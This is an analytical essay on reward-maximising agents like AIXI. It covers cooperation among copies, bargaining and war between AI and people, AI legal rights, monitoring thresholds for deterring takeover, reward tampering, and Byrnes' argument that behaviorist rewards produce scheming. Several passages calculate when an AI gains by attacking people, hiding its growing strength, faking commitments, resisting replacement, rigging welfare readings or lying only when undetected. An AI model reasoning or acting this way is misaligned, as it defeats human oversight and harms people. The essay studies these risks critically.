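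An embedded agent must never be completely certain what it will do. If it gave defection a probability of zero, the formula would divide by zero, and the agent could not work out what it could infer from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the agent must give every action some probability above zero. It is enough for the agent to count a universe in which everything happens at random among the possible ones.

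### Why similar agents might expect each other

Meulemans and colleagues say that similar agents are common because they may have a shared origin or have found the same solution to a similar problem. AI systems built from the same base model have a shared origin, and so do organisms with genes in common.

They also argue that an agent which prefers simple hypotheses will take seriously the possibility that its partner is similar to it. Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the agent and 10 more to add "and the partner is a copy". If the partner is instead a particular different agent, who also takes 100 bits to describe, the total is 200 bits. The universe with the copy takes 90 fewer bits to describe, so it gets $2^{90}$ times the weight.

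This comparison makes the copy look more probable than it is, because there may be as many as $2^{100}$ different partners of that length. Together they outweigh the copy by about a thousand to one. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the simplicity prior always links the agent to its environment to some degree, whichever universal machine defines program length. They measure the link by comparing the weight of a universe with the weight it would have if the agent's policy π and its environment ν were independent:

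$$S(\lambda) = \log_2 \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}.$$

In the table above, the universe in which both cooperate has a weight of 0.4, but its weight would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the moves were independent, so *S* is about 0.7 bits. If *S* is zero in every universe, an embedded agent behaves like an ordinary one. The theorem rules out *S* being zero everywhere for the simplicity prior, but it does not guarantee a link strong enough for cooperation.

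Experience can strengthen the link. Meulemans and colleagues consider two identical agents who do not know that they are identical. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and to isolate the effect of similarity, each cares only about the present round. Let α be the initial probability that the partner is a copy. Let *m* be the probability that an unrelated partner would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability of a copy is

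$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m},$$

and with the payoffs used here, the agents start to cooperate once it exceeds 1/3.

Suppose the prior probability α that the partner is a copy is 1%, and an unrelated partner would defect at random half the time. The probability *m* that an unrelated partner would have played the same way so far then halves every round, and after six rounds both agents switch to cooperation and cooperate forever. But if there is a 10% chance that an unrelated partner always defects, *m* never falls below 0.1, the probability of a copy never rises above about 9%, and two identical agents defect forever. They would need an α of about 5% to start cooperating. This is a realistic danger under a simplicity prior, because constant defection is a very short program. Direct evidence, such as knowing that the same company trained both agents, would probably raise the probability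 of a copy more than playing the game would.

### What the theorems prove

In a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma, each player takes the other's move as fixed, so both defect. The corresponding idea for embedded agents is the subjective embedded equilibrium, which has two conditions:

- Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its choice reveals.
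- What actually happens does not contradict those beliefs.

Suppose each player believes "I cooperate if and only if my partner does". Both then cooperate, which agrees with their belief. Neither finds out what would have happened if it had defected, so the second condition doesn't test what they believe about defecting.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game, if their beliefs leave every action possible and contain a grain of truth. If all the agents have the same beliefs, they also approach what the paper calls an embedded equilibrium, in which one shared account of how the agents depend on each other replaces their private beliefs. A similar but weaker theorem covers settings where agents observe different things and do not know the rewards in advance. A variant of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle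 meets the conditions of this theorem.

Mutual defection can also be a subjective embedded equilibrium, as in the example with constant defectors. In the more general settings, any set of deterministic policies can be one under some beliefs, because each agent may have a dogmatic prior that favours its own policy. So we can infer very little about how friendly agents will be from their convergence to such an equilibrium.

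AIXI might cooperate with a copy for a slightly different reason. Meulemans and colleagues show that an agent with ordinary hypotheses about its environment can also end up cooperating if it comes to believe that the environment copies its moves. It then believes, falsely, that its cooperation causes the partner's, but its predictions are correct as long as the partner really is a copy. They consider a high initial probability for such an environment hard to justify. However, a program that returns the agent's own move is very short, so in a bare game AIXI might well give it considerable weight. Poland and Hutter's copies could not reach this conclusion because they treated each other's moves as independent.

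### The objection from causal decision theory

Embedded agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news, whereas causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. A causal reasoner does not change the weights of the universes when it considers an action, because its choice does not change which universe it is in. In the example with four universes, the probability that the partner cooperates stays at 0.5 whichever action the reasoner considers. Cooperating then has an expected value of 1.5 and defecting 2.5, so a causal reasoner defects.

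Defenders of the causal theory say that the embedded agent confuses a sign with a cause. In a standard example, a gene causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who treats their choices as evidence may give up smoking because smoking would suggest that they have the gene, although quitting cannot remove it. Evidential theorists often reply that such a person can already feel the desire, so they would learn nothing new from smoking.

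Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for choosing evidential over causal reasoning. It allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning does not, and it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent causal interventions. Neither reason shows that the causal theory is wrong. The first will not persuade anyone who thinks the extra cooperation rests on a mistake, and the second is about what is convenient to build.

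A better reply is to question the assumption that an agent's policy can change while everything else stays the same. The argument "Whatever the copy does, I get one unit more by defecting" compares cases that differ only in the agent's move. If both run the same deterministic program on the same input, they must make the same move, so at least one case in each comparison is impossible. A causal theorist can accept this and still insist that the agent's move does not cause the copy's. On that view, two rational copies get 1 unit each, and the game rewards irrational players.

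The definition of a pure reward maximiser does not settle this dispute, because it leaves open whether the agent should calculate expected reward by treating its action as evidence or only as a cause. Even if both want only reward, a causal agent will defect against its copy and an evidential agent will cooperate.

### Would this cooperation reach people?

An embedded agent cooperates with a person only if its own choice is strong enough evidence of that person's choice. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the person will decide by the same reasoning, and otherwise regards the two choices as independent. Cooperating raises its estimate of the person's cooperation by 10 percentage points. This is worth 0.3 units, less than the 1 unit it gives up by cooperating, so the agent defects. Two systems with the same base model could easily pass the threshold of one third, but it seems much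 harder for an AI system and a human to reach. A person who defects out of fear or cooperates out of habit is not following the AI's reasoning, even if all good reasoners think alike in simple games.

Even a strong similarity gives the agent no reason to cooperate once it has seen the other's move. If a person cooperates first and the AI sees it, the AI's own choice is no longer evidence about what the person does. It gets 4 units by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so it defects, even against an exact copy. People who act slowly and visibly would often be in this position. Functional decision theory, which treats a decision as the output of a procedure that others may share, might avoid this result. Meulemans and colleagues leave it aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting and is not closely related to current prediction models.

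The agent cooperates because doing so is evidence that its partner is cooperating too, but the partner's cooperation has no value to it if the partner cannot affect its reward. In the earlier case of the neighbour who cannot retaliate or return a favour, an embedded agent would take the resource, just as AIXI does. Similarity could also make matters worse for people, since AI systems that trust each other because they are alike would find it easier to act together against everyone else.

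### Which minds should an agent expect to be?

A more radical way of extending the self does not require the other party to do anything. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought we could not determine whether egoism or utilitarianism is more rational. In *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, Leuenberger (2017) claims that a calculation could settle the question.

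The proposal builds on the philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment about a teleporter, which scans and destroys a person's body and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people say that the person has travelled, and others say that the person has died. Parfit concluded that what matters is a relation he called R, rather than personal identity. R consists of connections such as memory, intention and character. These connections come in degrees, so the line between oneself and others may be less important than it seems. In the proposal, Leuenberger replaces R with a number.

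A mind-state, in this theory, is a snapshot of a mind that is detailed enough to include its present pleasure and suffering. Leuenberger assumes that a universal machine running a random program produces a sequence of mind-states. An agent knows its current mind-state *a*, but not where in the sequence it is. From this he derives its expected total utility:

$$V(a) = \sum_b w(b \mid a)\,u(b), \qquad w(b \mid a) \approx \text{constant} \times 2^{-K(b \mid a)}.$$

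Here *u*(*b*) is the pleasure minus the suffering in mind-state *b*, and *K*(*b* | *a*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *b* from *a*. The weight *w*(*b* | *a*) is larger the more similar the two states are, and the states can belong to different people. Leuenberger then divides the weight that an agent gives to other people's later states by the weight it gives to its own, and averages this ratio over a population. If the average is close to 0, egoism is more rational, and if it is close to 1, utilitarianism is. He leaves finding the value to future research.

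A rough calculation suggests how much weight a pure reward maximiser might give other people. According to Leuenberger, the shortest description of a real mind-state consists of the laws of physics, which generate the history of the universe, and a program that finds the mind in that history. Starting from one's present state, "the same person tomorrow" should be easy to specify. Picking out one of eight billion other people takes up to 33 more bits, which reduces that person's weight to about one eight-billionth of one's own. Leuenberger's criterion would therefore class the agent as an egoist. But the criterion averages over individuals, so it doesn't reflect that the weights of all the others together would be about as large as one's own. Such an agent would ignore any single stranger, yet give up a day of happiness if this brought everyone else more than a day each.

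The answer also depends on assumptions that an egoist can reject:

- The agent counts every mind-state in the sequence, with a discount that depends only on the position. A rule that followed a single person would lead straight back to egoism.
- The utility function does not distinguish between people. Leuenberger defends this with Occam's razor, because a function that singles out one person needs extra information. But the razor is a guide to what is true, and an agent's goal is not a hypothesis about the world. AIXI counts the rewards on one channel, whether or not this is the simplest goal.
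- A different universal machine may change the weights by a large constant factor. Leuenberger suggests agreeing on one mechanism, but agreement would not make it correct.

He accepts that no experiment can test such theories, because the only relevant observation is one's current mind-state. He also assumes a deterministic universe for simplicity.

The theory might not protect people from AI systems even if it were true. Leuenberger points out that humans should give synthetic minds almost no weight if those minds are much harder to extract from a description of the physical world than human minds are. He considers engineering them that way so that people could exploit them. The same inequality implies that an AI should give human minds a weight of at most about one millionth, up to a constant factor, if they are 20 bits harder to extract than its own.

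Leuenberger says the weights do not express compassion but produce something closer to an altruistic motive than embedded reasoning does. He imagines a machine that makes everyone miserable while convincing its user that everyone feels great. An agent whose reward depends on how others seem to feel would use it, but an agent that follows his theory would not, because the sum it maximises includes others' actual feelings. The second agent does not treat their good as a means to anything else, so its *w* is positive by the definition used here.

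However, an agent that maximises this sum is not a pure reward maximiser. AIXI could give weight to someone else's reward only if it expected that reward to arrive on its own channel. It has good reason to expect this when it is about to copy itself. To expect it with anyone else, it would need a program in which its inputs switch to that person's. If the switch takes 40 bits to specify, the program's weight is about one in a trillion, and AIXI would still value only what it receives after the switch. The arguments from copies and similarity therefore show that a reward maximiser can behave altruistically in special cases, but it would need a different goal to have an altruistic motive.

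## Whether cooperation survives unequal power

Hutter expects the inhabitants of his virtual society to fight each other only when they gain from it. Computing power is scarce there, so agents that want as much of it as possible do better than agents with other goals. They spread while the others die out, and soon most of the population is competing for resources. Hutter writes that such agents will limit their hostility only where this serves them. He compares them with human societies, which have mostly replaced war with economic competition because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides.

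The comparison is little comfort to anyone too weak to inflict a loss, such as people who stay outside the virtual world. If its computers become more efficient without using more matter, Hutter thinks outsiders will merely stop understanding what happens inside it. If it turns more and more matter into computers, outsiders will have to compete with it for resources and can probably only flee. Fleeing would not work for long, because the expansion could in theory approach the speed of light.

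The inhabitants may not stay equal either. Hutter suggests that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead in intelligence might determine who survives or holds power, much as a split second can decide a race.

### When fighting pays

Suppose two agents want a prize of 100 units. An agent that fights for it wins with probability *p* and uses up *c* units whether it wins or loses, so fighting is worth 100*p* − *c* to it.

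| | First agent's chance of winning | Cost to each side | Fighting is worth to the first agent | Fighting is worth to the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Equals** | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| **Unequals** | 0.99 | 1 | 98 | 0 |

Equals do better to split the prize, since each gets 50 by splitting it and expects only 30 from fighting. The stronger of two unequal agents would turn down an equal split, because it expects to get almost twice as much by fighting.

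In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war, given that war destroys some of what they are fighting over. The two sides' expected gains from fighting add up to the prize minus both sides' costs, so there is always a peaceful split that both prefer to fighting. For the two equal agents, this is any split that gives the first between 30 and 70 units, while for the unequal agents the stronger has to get between 98 and 100.

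Fearon's argument therefore gives reason to expect a peaceful settlement, but not a decent one. If the weaker side needs 10 units to survive, any split the stronger side would accept leaves the weaker side with too little.

The argument also assumes the two sides agree about the odds. Suppose fighting costs each side 20 units, and an AI knows it would win with probability 0.95, while people believe the odds are even. The AI will accept no less than 75 units and people no less than 30, which together exceed the prize. The AI could correct people's mistake by demonstrating its strength, but this might also teach them how to stop it.

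### A promise the stronger side can break

Even with full information, a deal can fail if one side is becoming stronger and cannot bind itself to keep its word. Fearon called this a commitment problem.

Suppose people and an AI have 100 units to divide this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war takes everything from then on. In a war this year, the AI would win with probability 0.3, and each side would lose 20 units in the fighting. In a war next year, the AI would win with probability 0.99, and each side would lose 1 unit.

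- War this year is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to people and 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 to the AI.
- Over the two years, a deal that gives people 140 and the AI 60 is better for both.
- Next year, however, the AI can get 98 by fighting, so it will leave people at most 2. Even if they get all 100 units this year, they end up with no more than 102.

People are therefore better off attacking this year, although both sides would prefer the deal. An AI that foresees this has a reason to hide how fast it is improving. If the shift in power were smaller, so that the AI's chance of winning next year were only 0.8, people could expect as much as 21 units then, and waiting would be better than war.

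A person might keep the promise out of a sense of honour, but a pure reward maximiser will keep it only if breaking it would reduce its total reward. In this example, breaking it would greatly increase that reward.

### Would a superintelligence cooperate because it is rational?

The AI researcher Mark Waser drew a much more hopeful conclusion from game theory and evolution, arguing that greater intelligence goes with greater cooperation. In 2011 he called his position "rational universal benevolence". In his forum post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, he proposes that agents should not be selfish or short-sighted, and should promote the goals of all beings equally, including their own.

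*Waser's 3 Goals of Morality* argues from self-interest. An agent wants to achieve its goals, but it is social by nature and depends on a community. A rational community punishes members who behave unethically, if only by refusing to help them, so the agent should behave ethically to get assistance and avoid interference. The paper also appeals to history and evolution, where cooperation is a stable outcome but submitting to slavery when not forced to is not.

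The argument is sound for an agent that needs the community's help and has to fear its punishment. But Waser's premise that the agent is social by nature, though true of humans, has no counterpart in AIXI's formula. His reasons also don't support his conclusion that an agent should consider everyone's goals equally. They give it cause to consider other beings' goals only to the extent that those beings can help or hinder it.

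In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) examine three ways intelligence might lead to benevolence: the agent might find benevolence useful, acquire a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They consider each insufficient or unlikely unless people design the system with benevolence in mind. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Cannon (2010) reports the main objection to the first, from a talk by Fox: the usefulness of benevolence depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent, and people may be unable to do this to a superintelligence.

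Fox and Shulman seem clearly right on this point, and the bargaining example explains why. At *p* = 0.99 and *c* = 1, an agent with no concern for others gives up the prospect of 98 units if it agrees to share equally, however intelligent it is. But their thesis denies only that intelligence guarantees benevolence, so selfish agents may still cooperate in some circumstances. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a wiki entry that Fox helped to write, acknowledges that cooperation is useful for many different goals, but holds that an AI system with general intelligence must value human welfare as an end in itself to be good for humanity.

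Waser could reply that a superintelligence would face a whole community. An agent that beats any single opponent with near certainty may have only an even chance against all of them together, in which case an equal split is again better than fighting. Hutter similarly suggests that constructive global collaboration might one day replace economic competition, as long as the community can quickly and effectively eliminate violators. This might require a single powerful world government, little privacy and severe limits on individual freedom.

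Strong members of the community need a reason to defend weak ones. If three parties share 100 units equally, each gets about 33. Two of them could take the third's share and have 50 each, and if the third is weak, they would lose almost nothing by doing so. They will refrain if they expect to need the third party later, or if each fears that the other will attack it next. A community of selfish agents can therefore protect a weak member, but it does so reliably only when the strong members would lose something if the weak one disappeared.

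### Trade and legal rights

Trade is one way to give them something to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They argue that this would protect people, whether or not AI systems are conscious or deserve rights for their own sake.

Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner has good reason to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%. The first system then has a reason to resist, and other people, including governments, will probably side with the owner. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma, in which attacking means trying to disable the other side permanently. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff.

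| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Both sides attack, although each would get three times as much from peace. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

Salib and Goldstein show that a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed can secure peace between an AI and people, but only a fragile one. Suppose that, with this right, an AI that lets people exploit its labour gets 1,500 units and people get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to a mutual attack, which would bring it 1,000, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone, which would bring them 3,000. But if a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. People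 also give something up by respecting the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep doing so.

Contracts leave both sides better off. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it, but courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as a new vaccine in return for computing time. If each bargain earns each side 3 units, both have earned 5,001 after 1,667 bargains, which is more than either could have gained by attacking.

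Trade can also ease the commitment problem. Salib and Goldstein call the version of this problem with a rising power the Thucydides Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's alarm at the growth of Athens. In the two-year example, suppose that peaceful trade brings each side 7 units a year. People can then get up to 107 units this year. Next year the AI needs 98 units to prefer peace, but it gets 7 from trade, so it will accept a share of 91. People get the other 9, plus their own 7 from trade. Peace is therefore worth up to 123 units to people over the two years, compared with 120 for war. If trade with people were no longer worth anything next year, trade this year would have to bring people more than 18 units to prevent the war.

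### What the trading model leaves out

*Beyond Control*, a forum post supporting the proposal, calls control without rights dangerously unstable. That may well be true, but peace through trade also has weaknesses.

Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as the dominant strategy once contracts are available. This is too strong, since a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth *V* to each side in total, and *q* is the probability that the other side will keep the peace, then keeping the peace is better only if

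$$q > \frac{1000}{V - 4000}.$$

The required trust is 50% when *V* is 6,000 and about 17% when *V* is 10,000. The game has become a very dangerous Stag Hunt. The law could help here in a different way, by giving both sides shared expectations about how the other will act, and Salib and Goldstein also assign it this role.

They leave discounting out of the model and say that including it would generally mean only that more bargains are needed. This holds only for very patient agents. With a discount factor of γ per bargain, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − γ), which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. A 0.1% risk after each bargain that trade will end for good makes the whole series worth 3,000, and attacking is then better. (The figures are only illustrative. With thousands of bargains a day, the risk per bargain could be far smaller.)

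Salib and Goldstein also assume that nobody knows in advance how many bargains there will be. But AIXI's lifetime is fixed, so it would attack a trusting partner if fewer than 1,667 bargains were left.

The model also assumes that an attacker gets 5,000 units once and then nothing, while trade continues to create wealth without limit. But a victorious AI could keep producing things with the resources it had captured, and this matters most when power is unequal. If it could make 2 units alone in the time that one bargain takes, trade would have to continue for more than 5,000 bargains to catch up with an attack. If it could make 3, trade would never catch up. The AI therefore has to compare what it can produce together with people to what it can produce alone using everything people now own.

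Salib and Goldstein restrict their proposal to AI systems of moderate power, for which an all-out conflict would be risky. They accept that a much stronger system might neither need nor fear people, in which case granting it rights would not make people safer. But they expect the moderate range to be wide, because people may remain useful trading partners even when AI systems are better at every task.

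Their reason is comparative advantage, the economic principle that an agent can gain by leaving a task to someone who is worse at it. Suppose that in an hour an AI can either do research worth 1,000 units or inspect 10 machines, while a person can inspect 5. The AI gives up 100 units of research for each machine it inspects, so an hour of the person's work saves it 500 units. It should be willing to pay up to that amount for the hour.

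This is a good reason to hire people instead of ignoring them, but it does not rule out robbing them. The calculation assumes that people own the land and energy they live on. If the resources that support one hour of human work could run another copy of the AI for an hour, the AI would earn 1,000 units from them, twice what the human work is worth. An AI strong enough to take those resources without much risk would gain by doing so.

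Evidence from human conflicts mostly supports the view that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review in which about twice as many studies linked trade to peace as found the opposite. They also cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in most such cases, each side can still do the other considerable harm.

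One of their historical examples is closer to this problem. In Portugal, the Inquisition targeted the wealthiest Jewish merchants because it could confiscate their property. This badly damaged the country's commerce and made foreign merchants reluctant to do business there. The victims' usefulness to the economy did not save them, because the inquisitors kept the assets and others bore most of the loss. Salib and Goldstein use the example to explain why trading partners need legal protection from violence. It also suggests that such protection does little when the stronger party controls the courts or can ignore them.

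### Detection, dependence and commitment

Let *V* be the total reward a pure reward maximiser expects if it keeps cooperating, *W* what it expects after a successful takeover, and *L* what it expects after a failed one. If people detect and stop an attempt with probability *d*, the agent keeps cooperating as long as

$$V \ge (1-d)\,W + d\,L, \quad\text{that is, as long as}\quad d \ge \frac{W-V}{W-L}.$$

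In the earlier example, where honest work earned 600 units and capturing the reward signal earned 900, people had to stop one attempt in three. If they let a failed agent go back to work worth 500 units, they would have to stop three in four. They must also discover the attempt while they can still stop it. The agent acts on its own estimate of *d*, so excellent monitoring will not deter an agent that underestimates *d*.

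Monitoring is unnecessary if the agent depends on people so much that *W* is lower than *V*. Salib and Goldstein mention cleaner fish that swim safely into the mouths of predators and feed on the debris there. A predator could swallow one, but presumably gains more from clean teeth than from a tiny meal. People would be equally safe if they supplied something valuable that the agent could neither produce nor take by force. Because the agent plans for its whole life, the dependence has to last. If machines can replace people in ten years, *W* includes all the years after that.

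People can offer a pure reward maximiser reward itself, which takes them almost no effort to provide. If honest work brought 0.95 units per cycle instead of 0.6, the agent in the example would receive 950 over its 1,000 cycles. It would then prefer to keep working even if a takeover, worth 900, were certain to succeed. With 10,000 cycles left, honest work would bring 9,500 and a successful takeover 9,900, so people would have to stop only about 4% of attempts to make honest work the better option. Generous rewards might therefore achieve more than strict surveillance. However, people can steer the agent only if they can also withhold reward, and this power makes them a threat to it.

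The agent also has to trust people to keep rewarding it. If it expects them to switch it off soon, so that cooperation is worth only 10 units, people would have to stop about 99% of attempts. This is probably the best argument for giving such an agent enforceable rights, because people who cannot credibly commit to treating it well need almost perfect control over it.

The agent's own promises are harder to secure. In the two-year example, a binding promise would bring the AI 60 units instead of the 40 it expects from war, so it would gain by binding itself while it is weak. It could let people install a control that it will never be able to remove, or change its goal so that it will want to keep the deal. But an agent that only pretends to bind itself gets its share this year and almost everything next year, so people would have to be able to tell whether the control or the new goal was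 real. If the agent did change its goal, it would no longer be a pure reward maximiser.

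## Whether training or reward design can make it care about others

With deterrence and trade, people's safety depends on the agent's calculations. They would be safer if the agent cared about them, and one might hope to make it care by raising it well. Hutter thinks that AIXI's social behaviour probably depends on its upbringing. He expects that even crude teachers can educate it as long as their rewards are biased in the right direction.

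### What an upbringing can change

If a teacher rewards sharing, AIXI rules out the programs in which sharing earns no reward, and so comes to expect reward from sharing. Training can change only these expectations, not AIXI's goal of maximising reward.

Beliefs alone can still greatly change what AIXI does. In Hutter's example, AIXI will likely kill itself if its teachers have raised it to believe that it will then go to heaven, where it gets the maximal reward forever, but likely won't if it expects to go to hell, where it gets the minimal reward forever.

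Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and AIXI has 1,000 cycles left in which it could earn 0.6 each. Life is then worth 600 units, and heaven, which would give a reward of 1 per cycle until the final cycle *m*, is worth 1,000. If AIXI expects nothing after death except possibly heaven, it will kill itself once it considers heaven more than 60% probable. Hell would give a reward of 0 per cycle on this scale, which is no worse than ceasing to exist. It would give AIXI another reason to avoid death only if rewards could be negative.

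AIXI would need a reason to believe its teacher's claim that heaven exists. Suppose the teacher has been right about everything AIXI could check. This record fits a program in which everything the teacher says is true, but also one in which the teacher is wrong only about heaven. If the exception takes 5 extra bits, the second program has 1/32 of the first one's weight, so AIXI gives heaven a probability of about 97%. It cannot test this belief directly without dying. But a single false statement about anything else would rule out the first program. If AIXI caught its teacher saying whatever kept it obedient, it would presumably start to doubt heaven too.

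### How long taught kindness lasts

AIXI can more easily check a lesson such as "people will punish you if you cheat them". Suppose its upbringing has left it with two hypotheses about secret cheating. The first is that people discover it half the time, and the second is that they never do. AIXI initially considers the first hypothesis 1,024 times as probable as the second.

Each act of secret cheating that goes undiscovered halves this ratio. AIXI can observe such acts without cheating anyone itself, by watching other people get away with it. If cheating gains AIXI 1 unit and being discovered loses it 10, honesty is better as long as the first hypothesis has a probability above 20%. After ten undiscovered acts, the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after thirteen AIXI starts to cheat. A more thorough upbringing, which made the first hypothesis about a million times as probable as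 the second, would delay this only until the twenty-third act.

If AIXI never sees anyone cheat, it may try cheating as an experiment, as it did with the neighbour's resource. It could gain less from the experiment the less time it has left to live. So if the same opportunity keeps coming up and experimenting isn't worthwhile when AIXI leaves its teachers, it won't become worthwhile later unless AIXI learns something new.

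Teaching AIXI that people reward kindness will keep it kind for longest if they really do and continue to do so, because its experience will then confirm what it was taught. But this does not protect people once the agent knows they can neither reward nor punish it.

A teacher could also try to protect other people by promising heaven to the kind, since AIXI can't check this promise while it lives. The teacher would have to add that those who kill themselves don't go to heaven, or AIXI might do a few good deeds and then kill itself. Even if this worked, AIXI would be kind for the reward it expected in heaven, whereas parents usually hope their child will come to value kindness for its own sake.

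### Putting other people's welfare into the reward

Designers could instead change what the agent gets reward for. Let its reward in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma be its own payoff plus *w* times the other player's payoff. With the usual payoffs, its rewards are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 + 3*w* | 4*w* |
| **Defect** | 4 | 1 + *w* |

Whether the other player cooperates or defects, cooperating brings the agent 3*w* − 1 more than defecting, so it does better by cooperating when *w* is above 1/3. With a weight of 1/2, for example, cooperating gets it 4.5 instead of 4 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1.5 against a defector.

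The right weight depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 4, the agent would need a *w* above 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, but only above 1/4 to cooperate with a defector. With a weight of 1/2, it would therefore defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which its designers probably wouldn't want. With a weight of 1, the agent maximises the total payoff and cooperates in both versions of the game.

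The calculation assumes that the reward includes the other player's actual payoff. Outside games, the agent receives only a measurement of someone's welfare, such as the hospital patient's health score, so its reward is its own payoff plus *w* times that measurement.

Suppose the agent can pay 2 units to fix the reading at 10. It then does best to defect, because the reading no longer depends on how the other player is doing. Against a cooperator, the agent's rewards are:

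| Weight *w* | Cooperate | Defect | Fix the reading and defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 4.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

Without a weight on the instrument's reading, the agent has no reason to tamper with the instrument. If the weight is high enough to make cooperation better than defection, tampering with the reading is better still, and raising the weight further increases tampering's advantage over cooperation.

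Designers could cap the reading at 3, the value that honest cooperation produces. Rigging the reading, a small-scale form of reward tampering, would then save the agent only the 1 unit that cooperation takes. Rigging takes 2 units, so it isn't worthwhile in a single round. But if the reading stays rigged, the agent uses the 2 units once and saves 1 unit in every round, so it gains if there are more than two rounds.

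The agent might also interfere with the person instead of the instrument. If the reward depends on how happy someone looks, drugging them may raise it more easily than doing them a favour.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthless agents

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes also uses the drug as an example in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026). He argues that artificial superintelligence will be ruthless unless someone finds a new technique to prevent it. He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever it benefits and does not care whether anyone lives or dies. This is close to the narrow sense of "psychopath" that could apply to AIXI.

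Byrnes starts from the fact that impressive achievements need an explanation. An AI system that founds and runs innovative companies for years, or invents new sciences, could not do this by choosing its actions at random. He thinks there are only two explanations that work in practice:

- The system wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that bring them about. Byrnes calls this consequentialism. It is how reinforcement learning agents and planning algorithms work.
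- The system learns to predict what a skilled person would do and then does the same. This is imitative learning, which Byrnes considers the source of almost all the abilities of large language models.

A system that imitates people also copies their restraint, because the people it imitates are mostly not ruthless. A system that searches for whatever achieves its goal has no such restraint by default. It can act on "it is good if the human is happy" by planning to drug the human, and it can treat "it is bad to lie" as "it is bad to get caught lying".

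Byrnes then argues that imitation alone cannot produce superintelligence. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and doubts that they would achieve anything comparable to what people did when they started with almost nothing and invented writing, science and industry. He argues that either language models will never become superintelligent, and developers will find another method that relies on consequentialism, or someone will modify the models to rely on it. He reaches the same conclusion in both cases, so it does not depend on his low opinion of what language models can become.

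The first step of the argument seems right. The claim that there are only two explanations is weaker. When a reader asked him to justify it, Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also achieve impressive things, but probably not superintelligence. He added that if there were another promising approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That he hasn't heard of one is some evidence that none exists, but an approach can be promising before anyone notices it.

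Humans are the obvious counterexample to the idea that consequentialist agents must be ruthless. They pursue outcomes well enough to have built a civilisation, and most of them aren't ruthless. Byrnes accepts this and explains it by the social instincts that evolution gave them. He therefore claims that nobody yet knows how to give an artificial agent anything equivalent, and he is working on finding a way.

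He recommends putting the words "ruthlessly maximise" in front of any proposed reward. "The supervisor presses the approve button" suggests an agent that tries to be helpful, but "ruthlessly maximise how often the supervisor presses the approve button" suggests one that might kidnap the supervisor's children. A reward based on a trained model's judgement of good behaviour has a similar problem, because a strong optimiser will look for strange inputs that the model wrongly rates highly.

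### Rewards for outward behaviour

Byrnes gives a more detailed argument in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent visibly does or on the state of the world. Almost all rewards in the research literature are behaviorist, from points in a video game to scores from a model trained to tell good answers from bad ones. With such rewards, a penalty for lying looks the same from outside as a penalty for getting caught lying.

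More careful monitoring does not solve the problem. Suppose, for example, that an agent has 100 opportunities to lie and its supervisors would detect 90 of those lies. An undetected lie gains the agent 1 unit of reward, and a detected one loses it 5.

| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never lie | 0 |
| Always lie | 10 − 450 = −440 |
| Lie only when nobody will notice | 10 |

Detecting 99 lies out of 100 would reduce the last figure to 1, but that would still be better than honesty. A higher penalty wouldn't change the figure, because an agent that follows this policy is never penalised.

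Penalties do matter if the agent misjudges when it is safe to lie. With a penalty of 5, honesty is the better policy if supervisors detect more than one in six of the lies the agent considers safe. With a penalty of 99, the threshold is one in a hundred. Harsh penalties can therefore make an agent honest if it predicts its supervisors poorly, but they have less effect as its predictions improve.

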